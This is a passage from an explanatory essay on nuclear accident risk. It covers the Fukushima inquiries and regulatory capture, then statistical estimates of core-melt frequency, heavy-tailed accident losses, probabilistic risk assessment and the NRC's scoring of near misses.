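Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up its own Fukushima inquiry, the Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC). It interviewed more than a thousand people and reported in July 2012. Its chairman, the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "man-made" and wrote that those responsible could and should have foreseen and prevented it. NAIIC blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

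The Japanese parliament's investigation of Fukushima found regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the industry it was supposed to control. TEPCO and the other power companies knew more about their plants than the officials did, and they used this advantage to delay or soften new requirements. The regulators also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. TEPCO privately doubted its tsunami estimate, and regulatory capture explains why nobody outside the company forced it to act.

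The government had appointed a separate committee under Yotaro Hatamura, an engineer who studies failures. He said at the outset that he would not pursue individual responsibility, because he wanted witnesses to speak freely. His committee also criticised TEPCO and the regulators for failing to prepare, but it looked more closely at what people did during the accident. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences chapter, its interim report highlighted poor communication within the government, and between the government, TEPCO's headquarters and the plant's operators. This delayed essential steps such as releasing pressure and pumping in water. The body that forecast the spread of radioactivity reported to a different ministry from the one managing the accident, so its results did not reach the public or the managers in time.

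The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) is milder in tone. The agency said a major factor was the widespread assumption in Japan that the country's nuclear plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable. This is compatible with capture, since officials who believe a plant is safe have little reason to resist its owner. But the two findings call for different remedies. A government can deal with capture by separating the regulator from the industry, though an independent regulator may still share the industry's assumptions.

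The inquiries also disagreed about the physical evidence. NAIIC could not rule out that the earthquake had damaged pipes in Unit 1 and caused a small leak before the tsunami arrived. Hatamura's committee and the IAEA found no sign that shaking had disabled the main safety equipment. Radiation kept people from inspecting much of the building, so all the inquiries relied heavily on instrument records and calculation. The question matters outside Japan because, if the earthquake alone had started the accident, every plant in an earthquake zone would have cause for concern, including those far from the sea.

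Kurokawa's English preface caused the most argument. It traced the accident's "fundamental causes" to "the ingrained conventions of Japanese culture", such as a reluctance to question authority, in a passage missing from the Japanese version. Culture is a weak explanation, because the Onagawa plant, further up the coast, shut down safely. It was nearer the centre of the earthquake and met a tsunami of about 13 metres, but its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it on ground almost 15 metres above the sea. Tohoku Electric and TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, were both Japanese companies and answered to the same regulator. National culture therefore does not explain why Tohoku Electric built so much higher, and regulatory capture does not fully explain it.

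### "Our reactors are different"

Blaming Japanese culture also gave foreign operators a reason to ignore the accident. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences chapter, Blandford and May write that the usual reply from abroad has three parts: we don't build our reactors that way, we don't operate them that way, and we understand the physics involved.

The first reply to Chernobyl, that Western reactors were different, was partly sound. The runaway in Unit 4 depended on boiling that increased the reactor's power, an effect most Western reactors don't have, and Western plants also had strong containments. An American company could reasonably decline to redesign its control rods in response to Chernobyl.

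When a plant differs from the one that had the accident, only the lessons that depend on that difference fail to apply. Blandford and May draw several lessons from Chernobyl that have nothing to do with its graphite, including that operators need accurate and timely information about the state of the reactor, and that somebody has to act on earlier events that warn of an accident. The accident at Three Mile Island, which had a Western-type reactor, had already provided evidence for both.

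Checking whether a reactor could repeat the last accident can also leave its own weaknesses unexamined. In 1983 the head of the IAEA's safety division wrote that the RBMK's design made a meltdown like Three Mile Island's practically impossible. Downer says Chernobyl soon disproved this, but strictly speaking it did not, because Chernobyl began with a power surge, not a loss of cooling water. The official's comparison with Three Mile Island showed little about the accidents the RBMK was prone to.

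Blandford and May reject all three replies for Fukushima, because other countries had reactors of the same design, Japanese operators did not work in a fundamentally different way, and nobody understood earthquakes and tsunamis well enough to predict them. Downer adds that the American manufacturer had played a leading part in getting the plant approved, and that 23 reactors of this type were still in use in the United States. An American plant far from the sea can reasonably ignore the height of the tsunami, but it still has to consider whether one event could disable all its sources of power. The reply about operation is perhaps a little stronger than Blandford and May allow, because the United States had separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion in 1974, which makes regulatory capture less likely but still possible.

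Downer examines how experts kept their credibility after Fukushima, even though they had assured the public that such an accident would not happen. One of the four defences he describes is that the safety assessment did not really fail, because the tsunami was beyond the plant's design basis. The American Nuclear Society suggested that the outcome could be considered a success, given the scale of the disaster. Downer answers that choosing the design basis is part of assessing the risk, so a wave far above it shows that the assessment was wrong. This is a persuasive criticism of the people who approved the plant, but not of the engineers who built it to the specification they received.

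Another defence is that the failed assessment was unrepresentative, because the reactor was old or the regulator was Japanese. Downer objects that regulators had repeatedly reviewed reactors of this type with updated methods and declared them safe. A third defence is that the assessment was sound but people broke the rules. Downer replies that people in every large organisation sometimes break rules, and that no set of rules covers every situation. An assessment that assumes perfect compliance therefore omits a known hazard, an error comparable to miscalculating the frequency of earthquakes.

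The last defence is that experts have found and corrected the error. Downer accepts that this improves assessments, but correcting one error doesn't show how many others remain. He grants that all four defences contain some truth, and that scientists are right not to abandon a theory at the first contrary result. If an amateur finds that water boils at 98 degrees, for example, the thermometer is probably faulty. In a related paper, Downer cautions against treating every such defence as deception, because evidence about complex technologies is often ambiguous.

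Operators' defences of their plants are easier to judge one at a time, because each rests on a claim that someone can check. An operator who says his plant is different can name the difference and show which part of the accident it would have prevented. An operator who says the fault is fixed can point to the new valve or the raised generator, but he cannot show in the same way that no other serious fault remains.

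## What a few accidents reveal about how often they happen

If the repairs made after each accident helped, core melts should have become rarer. A simple check is to divide the number of accidents by the reactor-years of operation. Commercial reactors have accumulated over 20,000 reactor-years in 36 countries, according to *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, a briefing from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is about one per 6,700. A fourth would have raised the rate by a third, so the figure means little without an estimate of how much chance could have shifted it.

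### What three accidents can establish

Statisticians usually begin with the Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. If λ is the number of accidents per reactor-year and T is the number of reactor-years, the expected number of accidents is λT. The probability of exactly k accidents is

e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!

Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years provide almost no basis for choosing between a rate of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years and a rate two and a half times as high, one per 4,000. At the lower rate, the expected number of accidents is two, and the chance of exactly three is 18 per cent. At the higher rate, the expected number is five, and the chance of exactly three is 14 per cent.

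A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of accident rates that fit the record reasonably well. At the lower end, the expected number of accidents is 0.62, and the chance of three or more is only 2.5 per cent. At the upper end, the expected number is 8.77, and the chance of three or fewer is 2.5 per cent. Dividing both expected numbers by 20,000 reactor-years gives an interval of about 3×10⁻⁵ to 4×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or from one accident per 32,000 reactor-years to one per 2,300.

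The IAEA listed 417 reactors in operation in July 2026. The best estimate for a fleet of that size is one accident every 16 years, but the uncertainty interval runs from one every five or six years to one about every 78 years.

Counting the five melted cores instead gives a best estimate of one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, with an interval of about 8×10⁻⁵ to 6×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. This interval is too narrow because the Poisson model assumes the meltdowns were independent, but one tsunami caused three of them.

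Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, count Fukushima once for this reason. They still count four core melts by the end of 2011 because they include a little-known accident at Dumfries, Scotland, in 1967. Four melts in 14,766 reactor-years is one per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95 per cent interval from one per 13,548 to one per 1,442. Including the 15 years since then, which have had no melts, would lower their estimate to about one per 5,000.

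Other definitions change the rate much more. IMechE, the British engineers' institution, gives one meltdown per 4,600 reactor-years, counting the 1957 fire at the Windscale military reactor but not Fukushima. The book chapter *General Conclusions* counts 11 melts and gets one per 1,300. The Chinese physicist He Zuoxiu, whom the campaign group WISE quotes in *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, counts 23 and gets one per 642.

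Rose and Sweeting leave out military and experimental reactors, which is reasonable in a study of commercial power. But the four melts they count do not include the partial melt at Leningrad in 1975, or one at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989 that the World Nuclear Association traces to badly made valves. Adding those two would give one melt per 2,500 reactor-years. An estimate of how often cooling fails should include them, though an estimate of harm to the public could ignore melts that damaged only a little fuel.

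Sauvons le Climat, a French group that favours nuclear power, complains in *Should We Do Without Nuclear Power for Fear of an Accident?* (2022) that people treat accidents as equally likely in every reactor, whatever its design, operator or regulator. But if accidents are independent, their total follows a Poisson distribution even when some reactors are more dangerous than others, and the rate is an average for the whole fleet. The group is right, however, that nobody should apply this average to a particular plant, or to a future fleet made up of different designs.

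### When nothing has happened

No power reactor has had a core melt since March 2011, a period of about 6,000 reactor-years. That record puts an upper limit on the rate of core melts, although the resulting best estimate of zero is too low to be credible.

The probability of no accidents in T reactor-years is e^(−λT). To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this probability to 0.05 and solve for λ. Since −ln 0.05 is 2.996, λT is very nearly 3, so the upper 95 per cent bound is 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The whole 5 per cent goes on one side here, because there is no lower end to find.)

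For the years since Fukushima, the upper bound is 3/6,000, or one accident per 2,000 reactor-years. That is more than three times the best estimate from the full record, which is one per 6,700. If the rate had stayed at one per 6,700, the chance of getting through 6,000 reactor-years without an accident would have been 41 per cent, so the quiet period alone is poor evidence that plants have improved.

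The rule also gives the amount of operating experience needed to prove a reactor design safe. If ten reactors of a new design each run for ten years without an accident, their 100 reactor-years of experience rule out only accident rates above 3 per cent per reactor per year. Showing that a design melts down less than once per 100,000 reactor-years would take 300,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. The world's reactors would need about 700 years to accumulate that much experience, so designers rely on models.

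### Starting from what engineers already believe

An engineer who has studied a plant's pumps and valves has some idea of its accident rate before any accident happens. The calculations so far leave out this knowledge, but Bayesian statistics includes it. The engineer expresses her belief as a probability distribution over possible rates, called the prior, and then updates it with the accident record to get a new distribution, called the posterior.

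When accident counts follow a Poisson distribution, the convenient prior for the accident rate is a gamma distribution. With shape *a* and rate parameter *b*, its mean is *a*/*b*. After *k* accidents in *T* reactor-years, the posterior is another gamma distribution, with shape *a* + *k* and rate parameter *b* + *T*. Using the prior is therefore like adding an imaginary record of *a* accidents in *b* reactor-years to the real one.

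Two hypothetical engineers both expect one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, or 5×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the figure an American government study reached in 1975. One is unsure, and her prior has shape 0.5 and rate parameter 10,000. The other is confident, and his prior has shape 5 and rate parameter 100,000. After three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, her estimate more than doubles to 3.5/30,000, or about 1.2×10⁻⁴, while his rises by only a third to 8/120,000, or about 6.7×10⁻⁵.

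The engineers still agree on the lowest plausible accident rate, but not on the highest. Each gives a range that has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true rate, and both ranges start just below 3×10⁻⁵. The confident engineer's range ends at 1.2×10⁻⁴, while the unsure engineer's extends to 2.7×10⁻⁴.

George Apostolakis and Ali Mosleh applied Bayesian methods to core melts in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence* (1979), combining experts' estimates with the operating record. The approach suits a field with few accidents, but it can also leave a mistaken belief nearly unchanged by the evidence. The confident engineer's prior carries as much weight as 100,000 reactor-years of operation, five times the industry's total, so he should be able to justify it. Before the accidents, he would have put the chance of three or more in 20,000 reactor-years at about 10 per cent. That is low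 enough to give him a reason, though a weak one, to reconsider his prior.

### Can the count show learning?

About a fifth of all reactor-years so far came before the end of 1986, and two of the three accidents happened in that period. The accident rate was about one per 2,000 reactor-years until then and about one per 16,000 afterwards, which looks like an eightfold improvement.

If safety had not improved, each accident would have had a one-in-five chance of falling in the first fifth of the reactor-years. The chance of at least two of the three falling there is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 0.10. Most researchers call a result significant only if this probability is below 0.05. Counting melted cores instead of accidents puts two of five in the early period and raises the probability to about 0.26, even if we wrongly treat the Fukushima cores as independent.

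Even 0.10 overstates the evidence, because anyone who draws the line at the end of 1986 knows that an accident happened that April. If the line moves back a year, the early period contains only Three Mile Island, and at a constant rate at least one of the three accidents would fall in that period nearly half the time. An analyst might try drawing the line just after each of the three accidents and report whichever choice makes the improvement look most impressive. Even if the rate had never changed, this analyst would find a result at least as striking as 0.10 about 23 per cent of the time.

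The count could also fail to show a real improvement. If the reforms after Fukushima had halved the accident rate, the chance of no accident since then would be 64 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if they had no effect. Halving the rate would therefore make an accident-free period only about one and a half times as likely.

A single accident can have a large effect on such estimates. Fukushima raised the world's count of accidents by half and its count of melted cores from two to five. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* cites an assessment in which Fukushima raised the estimated near-term risk by as much as 30 years of safety improvements had lowered it. The world's other reactors were no more dangerous after the tsunami than the week before, so either the earlier estimates were too low or the later ones were too high.

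### Counting smaller accidents as well

Researchers can study more events by including accidents in which no fuel melted, but the records are poor. Governments must report events at INES level 2 or above to the IAEA. Rose and Sweeting say the agency keeps these reports public for only 12 months, so they used a list from the British newspaper The Guardian and another by Benjamin Sovacool, an energy policy researcher.

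Using the 16 relevant events at INES level 2 or above on The Guardian's list, Rose and Sweeting fitted a model in which the accident rate falls by a fixed proportion with each extra reactor-year of world experience. Their best estimate was a slight fall, from 1.2 to 0.9 events per 1,000 reactor-years, but chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong 78 per cent of the time. When they left out the first two years, which had a single accident, the estimated trend turned upwards, though that could easily be chance too.

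They conclude that The Guardian's list contains no evidence of learning, at least after the first few years. This is correct, but it is weak evidence about whether operators learned, because there are only 16 events. Given their standard error, the data are compatible with anything from a sixfold fall in the rate to a nearly fourfold rise.

Sovacool's list had nearly 100 events, because it included any accident that killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage. With that many events, Rose and Sweeting could allow for a different pace of learning in the early years. The rate fell from 10 events per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010, and chance would produce such a trend only about 3 per cent of the time. A Bayesian analysis of the same list gave a similar result. Rose and Sweeting were unimpressed, because operating experience grew more than 150-fold over the same period, which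 means the rate fell by about 12 per cent with each doubling of experience.

Sovacool later worked with two risk researchers at ETH Zurich on a larger collection. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) compiled 174 events from 1946 to 2014 from English-language sources. They estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars, adding up destroyed property, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death. They measured frequency using only events that cost more than $20 million, since smaller ones often go unreported.

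Wheatley and colleagues fitted trend lines to the years before and after Chernobyl. They estimated about 10 events per 1,000 reactor-years just before the accident and about 4 just after it, and found no significant trend within either period. They expected the rate to be 2 or 3 events per 1,000 reactor-years by 2015, or about one event a year worldwide.

They chose Chernobyl as the dividing point after plotting the data, so they were free to draw the line after any accident they liked. A steady decline since 1970 also fits their data, and that decline is far too strong to put down to chance. The evidence that accidents became less frequent is therefore good, but the evidence for a sudden drop after Chernobyl is weaker.

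The two studies disagree less about frequency than their conclusions suggest. Rose and Sweeting found no learning in a list of 16 events, which could have revealed only a very large improvement. In Sovacool's longer list, they found about the same fall in frequency as Wheatley and colleagues did. But Rose and Sweeting modelled the fall as a smooth decline with experience, which cannot reproduce a sudden drop in 1986, and they expected experience to bring a much larger improvement.

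This agreement is not independent confirmation, because Sovacool supplied or helped to compile the data in both cases. American plants account for 54 of the accidents that Rose and Sweeting took from his list, a rate of about 13 per 1,000 reactor-years, compared with 3.7 in the rest of the world. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American plants had more accidents or whether newspapers and regulators in the United States published more of them, and more statistical analysis of the list can't settle the question.

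In *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents* (2013), Hofert and Wüthrich used an earlier version of Sovacool's data. They noticed a high rate of American reports after Three Mile Island and suspected an overreaction in reporting. If they are right, part of the later fall in reports was only a return to normal. They found no decline after 1988 in accidents costing over $20 million.

### Accidents without an average cost

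Counting events above a threshold gives a $30 million repair the same weight as the Fukushima accident. To estimate total risk, researchers also have to describe how losses vary in size, and that description depends even more on a handful of events.

According to Wheatley and colleagues, the pattern of losses changed around 1980, soon after Three Mile Island. Among events above $20 million, the median loss fell from $283 million to $77 million, but very large losses became a bigger share of the total. The losses since 1980 fit a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a loss above x is (x/u)^(−α), where u is the $20 million threshold and they estimate α at about 0.55.

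With that value of α, a loss ten times as large is 28 per cent as likely. Of all accidents that cost more than $20 million, about 28 per cent should cost more than $200 million, 8 per cent more than $2 billion and 2 per cent more than $20 billion. Statisticians call this distribution heavy-tailed because the probability of extreme values shrinks slowly.

A distribution with a tail this heavy has no finite mean. Losses between $200 million and $2 billion are 28 per cent as likely as those between $20 million and $200 million, but each is about ten times as large, so they add 2.8 times as much to the average. Each further tenfold range adds 2.8 times as much as the one before, and the sum grows without limit. This happens whenever α is 1 or less. In a real list of accidents, the average depends mostly on the largest accident. Wheatley and colleagues put the cost of Fukushima at $166 billion,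 about 60 per cent of the total for all 174 events.

Hofert and Wüthrich had already reported an infinite mean loss, with α at 0.56 for the 61 losses above $20 million on their list. They concluded that no finite premium could pay for unlimited insurance against nuclear accidents, and that safety work should focus on limiting their consequences.

When they fitted only the 19 largest losses, which give the most information about the tail, α rose to 0.79 with a standard error of 0.19. The usual 95 per cent range around that estimate extends to about 1.16. The mean is finite only if α is above 1, so their own figures don't rule out a finite mean.

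Actual losses also have a limit, because there is only so much property to destroy. Wheatley and colleagues calculate that the average loss worldwide is about $1.5 billion a year if Fukushima was the worst possible accident, and about $5.5 billion if an accident ten times as costly is possible. They see no sign in the data that losses have come close to a limit, so the maximum has to be estimated another way, such as by considering what would happen if a city near a reactor became uninhabitable.

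They also argue that the worst accidents do not fit the Pareto curve. They call these events "dragon kings", meaning extremes that a different process produces, such as a chain of failures that nobody can stop beyond a certain point. Their main evidence comes from a scale of radioactive releases on which each one-point rise means a tenfold increase. Of 15 events that scored above 3.5, four scored between 7 and 8 and the rest scored much lower. A model that treated disasters as a separate group fitted the data significantly better (p = 0.04).

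Three Mile Island is one of the four dragon kings, with a score of 7.9. This puts its release above Fukushima's, at 7.5, and close to Chernobyl's, at 8.0, which is hard to reconcile with how little harm the accident did and how much of its radioactive material the containment held. If the score is wrong, only three dragon kings would remain. The evidence from dollar losses is weaker still (p of about 0.1), and Wheatley and colleagues consider the sample too small to describe such a group with confidence.

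The cost data also have faults. Hofert and Wüthrich entered Fukushima at $28 billion, a first estimate about a sixth of the later $166 billion. This error hardly affects their main result because the calculation of α uses the logarithm of each loss. Substituting the later figure would lower α only from 0.564 to about 0.555, but it would have a far larger effect on any estimate of total or average cost.

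It is also unclear what an accident's cost in dollars measures. Chernobyl released far more radioactive material than Fukushima, but Wheatley and colleagues put its cost at $32 billion, about a fifth of Fukushima's. Clean-up standards, compensation and land prices all affect the total, so an accident looks worse when the government spends more on protecting people. The third most expensive event on their list is a 1995 coolant leak at Monju, an experimental Japanese reactor. No fuel melted, but they put the cost at $15.5 billion, compared with $2.8 billion for Three Mile Island.

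Wheatley and colleagues counted events across the whole fuel cycle, from mines to transport, but divided the total by the number of power reactors. Several of the costliest events happened outside power plants, including a 1957 accident at Rocky Flats, an American nuclear weapons factory, and an explosion the same year at Kyshtym, a Soviet plutonium works. The resulting rate is therefore not quite the chance of an accident at a reactor.

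Because the tail is so uncertain, forecasts of the next disaster vary widely. In 2015 Wheatley and colleagues gave a 50 per cent chance of a loss at least as large as Fukushima's within 50 years, using the highest of their accident rates and the heavier of their two tails. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) lengthened the period to between 65 and 150 years, with a standard error of about 50 per cent.

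Hofert and Wüthrich estimated a 1 per cent chance that nuclear accidents would cost the world more than $20 billion in a given year. The 2015 study estimated the same chance of losses exceeding a figure between $54 billion and $332 billion, depending on its assumptions. Both studies estimated that about one accident a year would cost more than $20 million, so the gap comes almost entirely from how they modelled the probability of very large losses.

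## Using risk models and near misses in place of accidents

Regulators can't wait for a new reactor design to run for 300,000 reactor-years before deciding whether to license it. But plants contain thousands of valves, pumps and switches, and their staff test them regularly, so engineers know roughly how often each kind fails. Probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, combines these failure rates into an estimate of how often the core would melt. European engineers usually call it probabilistic safety assessment.

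### A small event tree

An event tree begins with a disturbance and branches wherever the equipment or the crew can succeed or fail. Suppose something interrupts a reactor's cooling once in ten years and makes a relief valve open. The valve sticks open in 2 per cent of these cases. When it sticks, the crew and the backup pumps fail to replace the lost water 1 per cent of the time.

| Relief valve | Recovery | Outcome | Frequency per reactor-year |
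|---|---|---|---|
| Closes (98%) | Not needed | Core safe | 0.098 |
| Sticks open (2%) | Succeeds (99%) | Core safe | 0.00198 |
| Sticks open (2%) | Fails (1%) | Core damage | 0.00002 |

The frequency in the last row is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one core melt in 50,000 reactor-years. Engineers draw a tree for every disturbance they can think of and add up the frequencies of all the branches that end in core damage to get the plant's core damage frequency.

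The 2 per cent might come from maintenance records. For a system with many parts, such as an emergency power supply, engineers draw a fault tree, which traces a failure back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. If the supply fails only when two generators both fail, and each fails on 1 per cent of starts, multiplying the rates gives one double failure in 10,000 starts. That is right only if the failures are independent. If one in twenty generator failures has a cause that disables both, such as bad fuel, both will fail about six times in 10,000 starts.

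The 1 per cent chance of crew failure must likewise be the chance that recovery fails once the valve has stuck, because the two failures can be linked. At Three Mile Island, the stuck valve caused the gauge reading that misled the operators.

Real assessments are very large. The one for Leibstadt, a Swiss plant, has 309 event trees, 4,260 fault trees and more than 10,000 pages of documentation. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) use it as an example of how opaque these models have become, although one of them worked at the plant. A Level 1 assessment stops at core damage. Level 2 estimates how often a large amount of radioactivity would escape, which is typically about a tenth as often as core damage. Level 3, which is rarely done, estimates the harm to people and property.

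### The Rasmussen report and the Lewis review

Early estimates of accident risk were crude. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) recounts how General Electric argued in 1966 that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance per year of a catastrophic failure. The company reasoned that three major subsystems would all have to fail, and that each would fail once in a hundred years. The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that nothing could disable two of the subsystems at once.

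The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the NRC published in October 1975, was the first thorough risk assessment of American nuclear plants. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study, and engineers usually call it the Rasmussen report or WASH-1400, its document number. His team used event trees and fault trees to estimate that a core melt would occur about once every 20,000 reactor-years.

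In 1977 the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the report. In its findings the following year, the group said it thought the method was sound but the margins of error were much too narrow. The NRC then announced that it did not consider the study's estimates of overall risk reliable.

The accident at Three Mile Island did much to restore the reputation of probabilistic risk assessment, because it began with the kind of small leak that the Rasmussen report had warned about. One accident could not show whether the report's estimate of total risk was right, but a regulator who had used the report to set priorities would have been paying attention to such leaks.

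*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018) says that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) has supplemented the older rules in American regulation since 1995, and that most countries now require Levels 1 and 2. It describes PRA mainly as a basis for technical discussion between regulators and operators, and says that specialists long ago stopped treating its totals as the true risk. Regulators still set targets for those totals. The NRC's goal, as Raju notes, is less than one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years.

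### Scoring near misses

The Lewis group also recommended that the NRC apply the same kind of analysis to precursors whenever they occurred. The agency started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to do this.

American plants have to report certain failures and shutdowns to the NRC. Screeners discard about 85 per cent of the reports. For each of the rest, an analyst uses the NRC's computer model of the plant, marking whatever failed as failed and leaving everything that worked with its usual chance of failing. The model calculates the probability that core damage would have followed, which the NRC calls the conditional core damage probability.

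If the relief valve in the small event tree stuck open at a real plant, the analyst would change the probability of that failure from 2 per cent to 100 per cent. The event's score would then be 0.01, the probability that recovery fails.

Some reports concern equipment that was broken but wasn't needed at the time. Suppose an inspection finds that the valve would have stuck at any time in the past six months. The chance of a disturbance in that period was 0.05, so the chance of core damage was 0.05 × 0.01, or 5×10⁻⁴, instead of the usual 1×10⁻⁵. The NRC scores such a condition by the increase, here 4.9×10⁻⁴. An event usually counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

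The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists all the significant precursors the agency has identified. A fire at Browns Ferry, Alabama, in March 1975 has the highest score, 0.4. An engineer started the fire while looking for air leaks with a candle, and it disabled all of Unit 1's emergency cooling systems. The operators cooled the core with pumps meant for other jobs. An event at Rancho Seco, California, in March 1978 has the second-highest score, 0.3. Faulty instruments showed enough water in a steam generator, and the operators let it boil dry.

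The Davis-Besse incident of September 1977, the closest forerunner of Three Mile Island, scores only 0.001, and more than twenty other events from the years before the accident score higher. The low score may be fair, because the programme mostly scores events as they occurred, and the reactor was at low power. But a manager who started with the highest scores and worked down would have reached Davis-Besse late.

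Seven of the events on the list happened at Davis-Besse. In June 1985 the plant lost its main feedwater, an operator's error shut off the emergency supply, and the relief valve again failed to close properly. This time the crew shut the block valve. The list has 12 significant precursors from the 1980s, three from the 1990s and one since then, a corroded reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse in 2002.

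The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors in 2024, all minor, from 165 event reports. There were 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 per cent of the total risk.

The precursor rate had no significant trend over the decade, and the agency takes this as a sign that its oversight remains effective. That is weak evidence, because so much of the risk comes from two events that a real change could easily go unnoticed. The agency also found 16 precursors involving emergency diesel generators in three years, equalling the record set in 1990–92.

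### Adding up the scores

Analysts can estimate the accident rate from precursor scores even if no accident has happened. Suppose a group of plants has ten precursors scored at 10⁻³ and two at 10⁻² in 1,000 reactor-years. The scores add up to 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 expected core melts, or 3×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. A count of accidents would very probably have been zero. But the two larger precursors account for two-thirds of the estimate, so one more or one fewer of that size would change it by a third.

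In an ordinary probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), engineers predict how often each disturbance or failure will occur and multiply that frequency by the chance that core damage follows. When they analyze near misses, they take the frequency from the operating record and use a model only for the chance of core damage.

An analyst who adds up the scores carelessly will count some risks twice. In 1,000 reactor-years, plants like the one in the small event tree would have about 100 disturbances, and the valve would stick in two of them. Those two events score 0.01 each, which adds up to 0.02 core melts and gives the correct rate of 2×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.

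The analyst might also score the other 98 disturbances. The valve closed each time, but it had a 2 per cent chance of sticking, so each disturbance scores 0.02 × 0.01, or 2×10⁻⁴. Together they add almost 0.02, which nearly doubles the estimate. This counts the risk of a stuck valve twice, once for the disturbances in which it stuck and again for the chance that it could have stuck in the others.

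Since 1988 the NRC has excluded shutdowns in which no safety equipment failed. It considers them minor, but excluding them also removes much of the duplication. The NRC scores Three Mile Island as 1 because the core did melt. Wheatley and colleagues raise a related objection, that adding the accident to the sum at full value overstates the risk because the valve could have closed.

Other biases make the estimate too low. Plants do not usually have to report the failure of one pump or generator in a system that has several. Analysts also look back no more than a year for faults that overlapped with the one they are studying. The worst precursors may not have occurred yet. In the example, there is a 14 per cent chance that no valve sticks in 1,000 reactor-years. If none did, an analyst who scored only stuck valves would estimate the risk as zero.

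### Claimed rates and the accident record

Manufacturers and officials claim much lower rates for new reactors. Raju, a physicist, collected their figures for reactors built or planned in India. The French company Areva put the core damage frequency of its EPR at 7.08×10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. The American company Westinghouse gave 5.09×10⁻⁷ for its AP1000, and Indian officials gave 10⁻⁷ for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam. The highest of these figures is equivalent to one case of core damage in about 1.4 million reactor-years.

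Raju compared these claims with the record up to the end of 2012, which was eight damaged cores in 15,247 reactor-years. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, the expected number would be 0.0015, and the chance of even one accident would have been about one in 650. Starting with no preference for any rate, and making assumptions that favour the industry, he put the probability that the rate is 10⁻⁷ or lower at 4×10⁻²⁴. He found that the claims remain implausible even if safety improved greatly over time or differed greatly between regions.

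An obvious objection to Raju's argument is that none of the eight cores belonged to an EPR, an AP1000 or a reactor of the Kudankulam type. Raju has shown that the world's existing reactors melt down more often than once in ten million reactor-years, but the manufacturers claimed that rate only for their new designs. A new design may have more backup systems and a stronger containment, and grouping it with Chernobyl's reactors hides those differences.

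A fairer test compares the older plants with their own assessments. Sornette and colleagues report that these mostly give core damage frequencies between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year for light water reactors, which include pressurised and boiling water types. At 10⁻⁴, 15,000 reactor-years should bring 1.5 accidents, and the chance of three or more is 19 per cent. At 10⁻⁵, the chance of three or more is about one in 2,000. Leaving out Chernobyl, which was not a light water reactor, leaves two accidents, and the chance of at least two at 10⁻⁵ is about 1 per cent. The record therefore fits the top of the range but not the bottom, at least as an average for all plants.

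The result also depends on what counts as core damage. Raju includes the 1989 accident at Greifswald and two melts at Saint-Laurent in France, one of which involved 50 kg of fuel in a core of more than 100 tonnes. This makes six accidents if Fukushima is counted once, and the chance of that many at a rate of 10⁻⁴ is 0.4 per cent. Wheatley and his colleagues use a common definition that requires about 1 per cent of the core to melt, which excludes Greifswald and both Saint-Laurent accidents. They say the fuel at Greifswald overheated without melting. Their definition is closer to what a PRA predicts, so the three major accidents make the better comparison.

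If past accidents don't count against the manufacturers' figures because the designs are new, the accident record can't support those figures either. Confirming Areva's figure would take more than four million reactor-years without a meltdown. General Electric made the one-in-a-million estimate in 1966, and reactors it designed melted down at Fukushima in 2011. A buyer can reasonably ask what the manufacturers now do differently.

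Raju also argues that the industry's position on liability shows that it does not believe its own figures. This argument is less convincing, because a company might sensibly refuse unlimited liability for an accident that would bankrupt it, even if it believed the accident was very unlikely.

### Losses larger than the models predict

Sornette and colleagues considered three to five core melts too few for broad conclusions, so they used financial losses instead. They compared losses from the 99 events in an early version of Sovacool's list with those the Rasmussen report had predicted for 100 reactors. Events costing more than $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as predicted. The comparison is loose because the list covers several kinds of nuclear facility and its losses include lost production.

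A simple model can explain the large losses. In this model, an event escalates by one step with probability β, and each step multiplies the damage by a factor Λ. For example, suppose one event in five escalates at each step and the damage grows tenfold. Losses ten times as large are then a fifth as common, whatever the starting size. This gives a Pareto distribution with exponent ln(1/β)/ln Λ, or 0.70 in this example, which is about the exponent found in the data.

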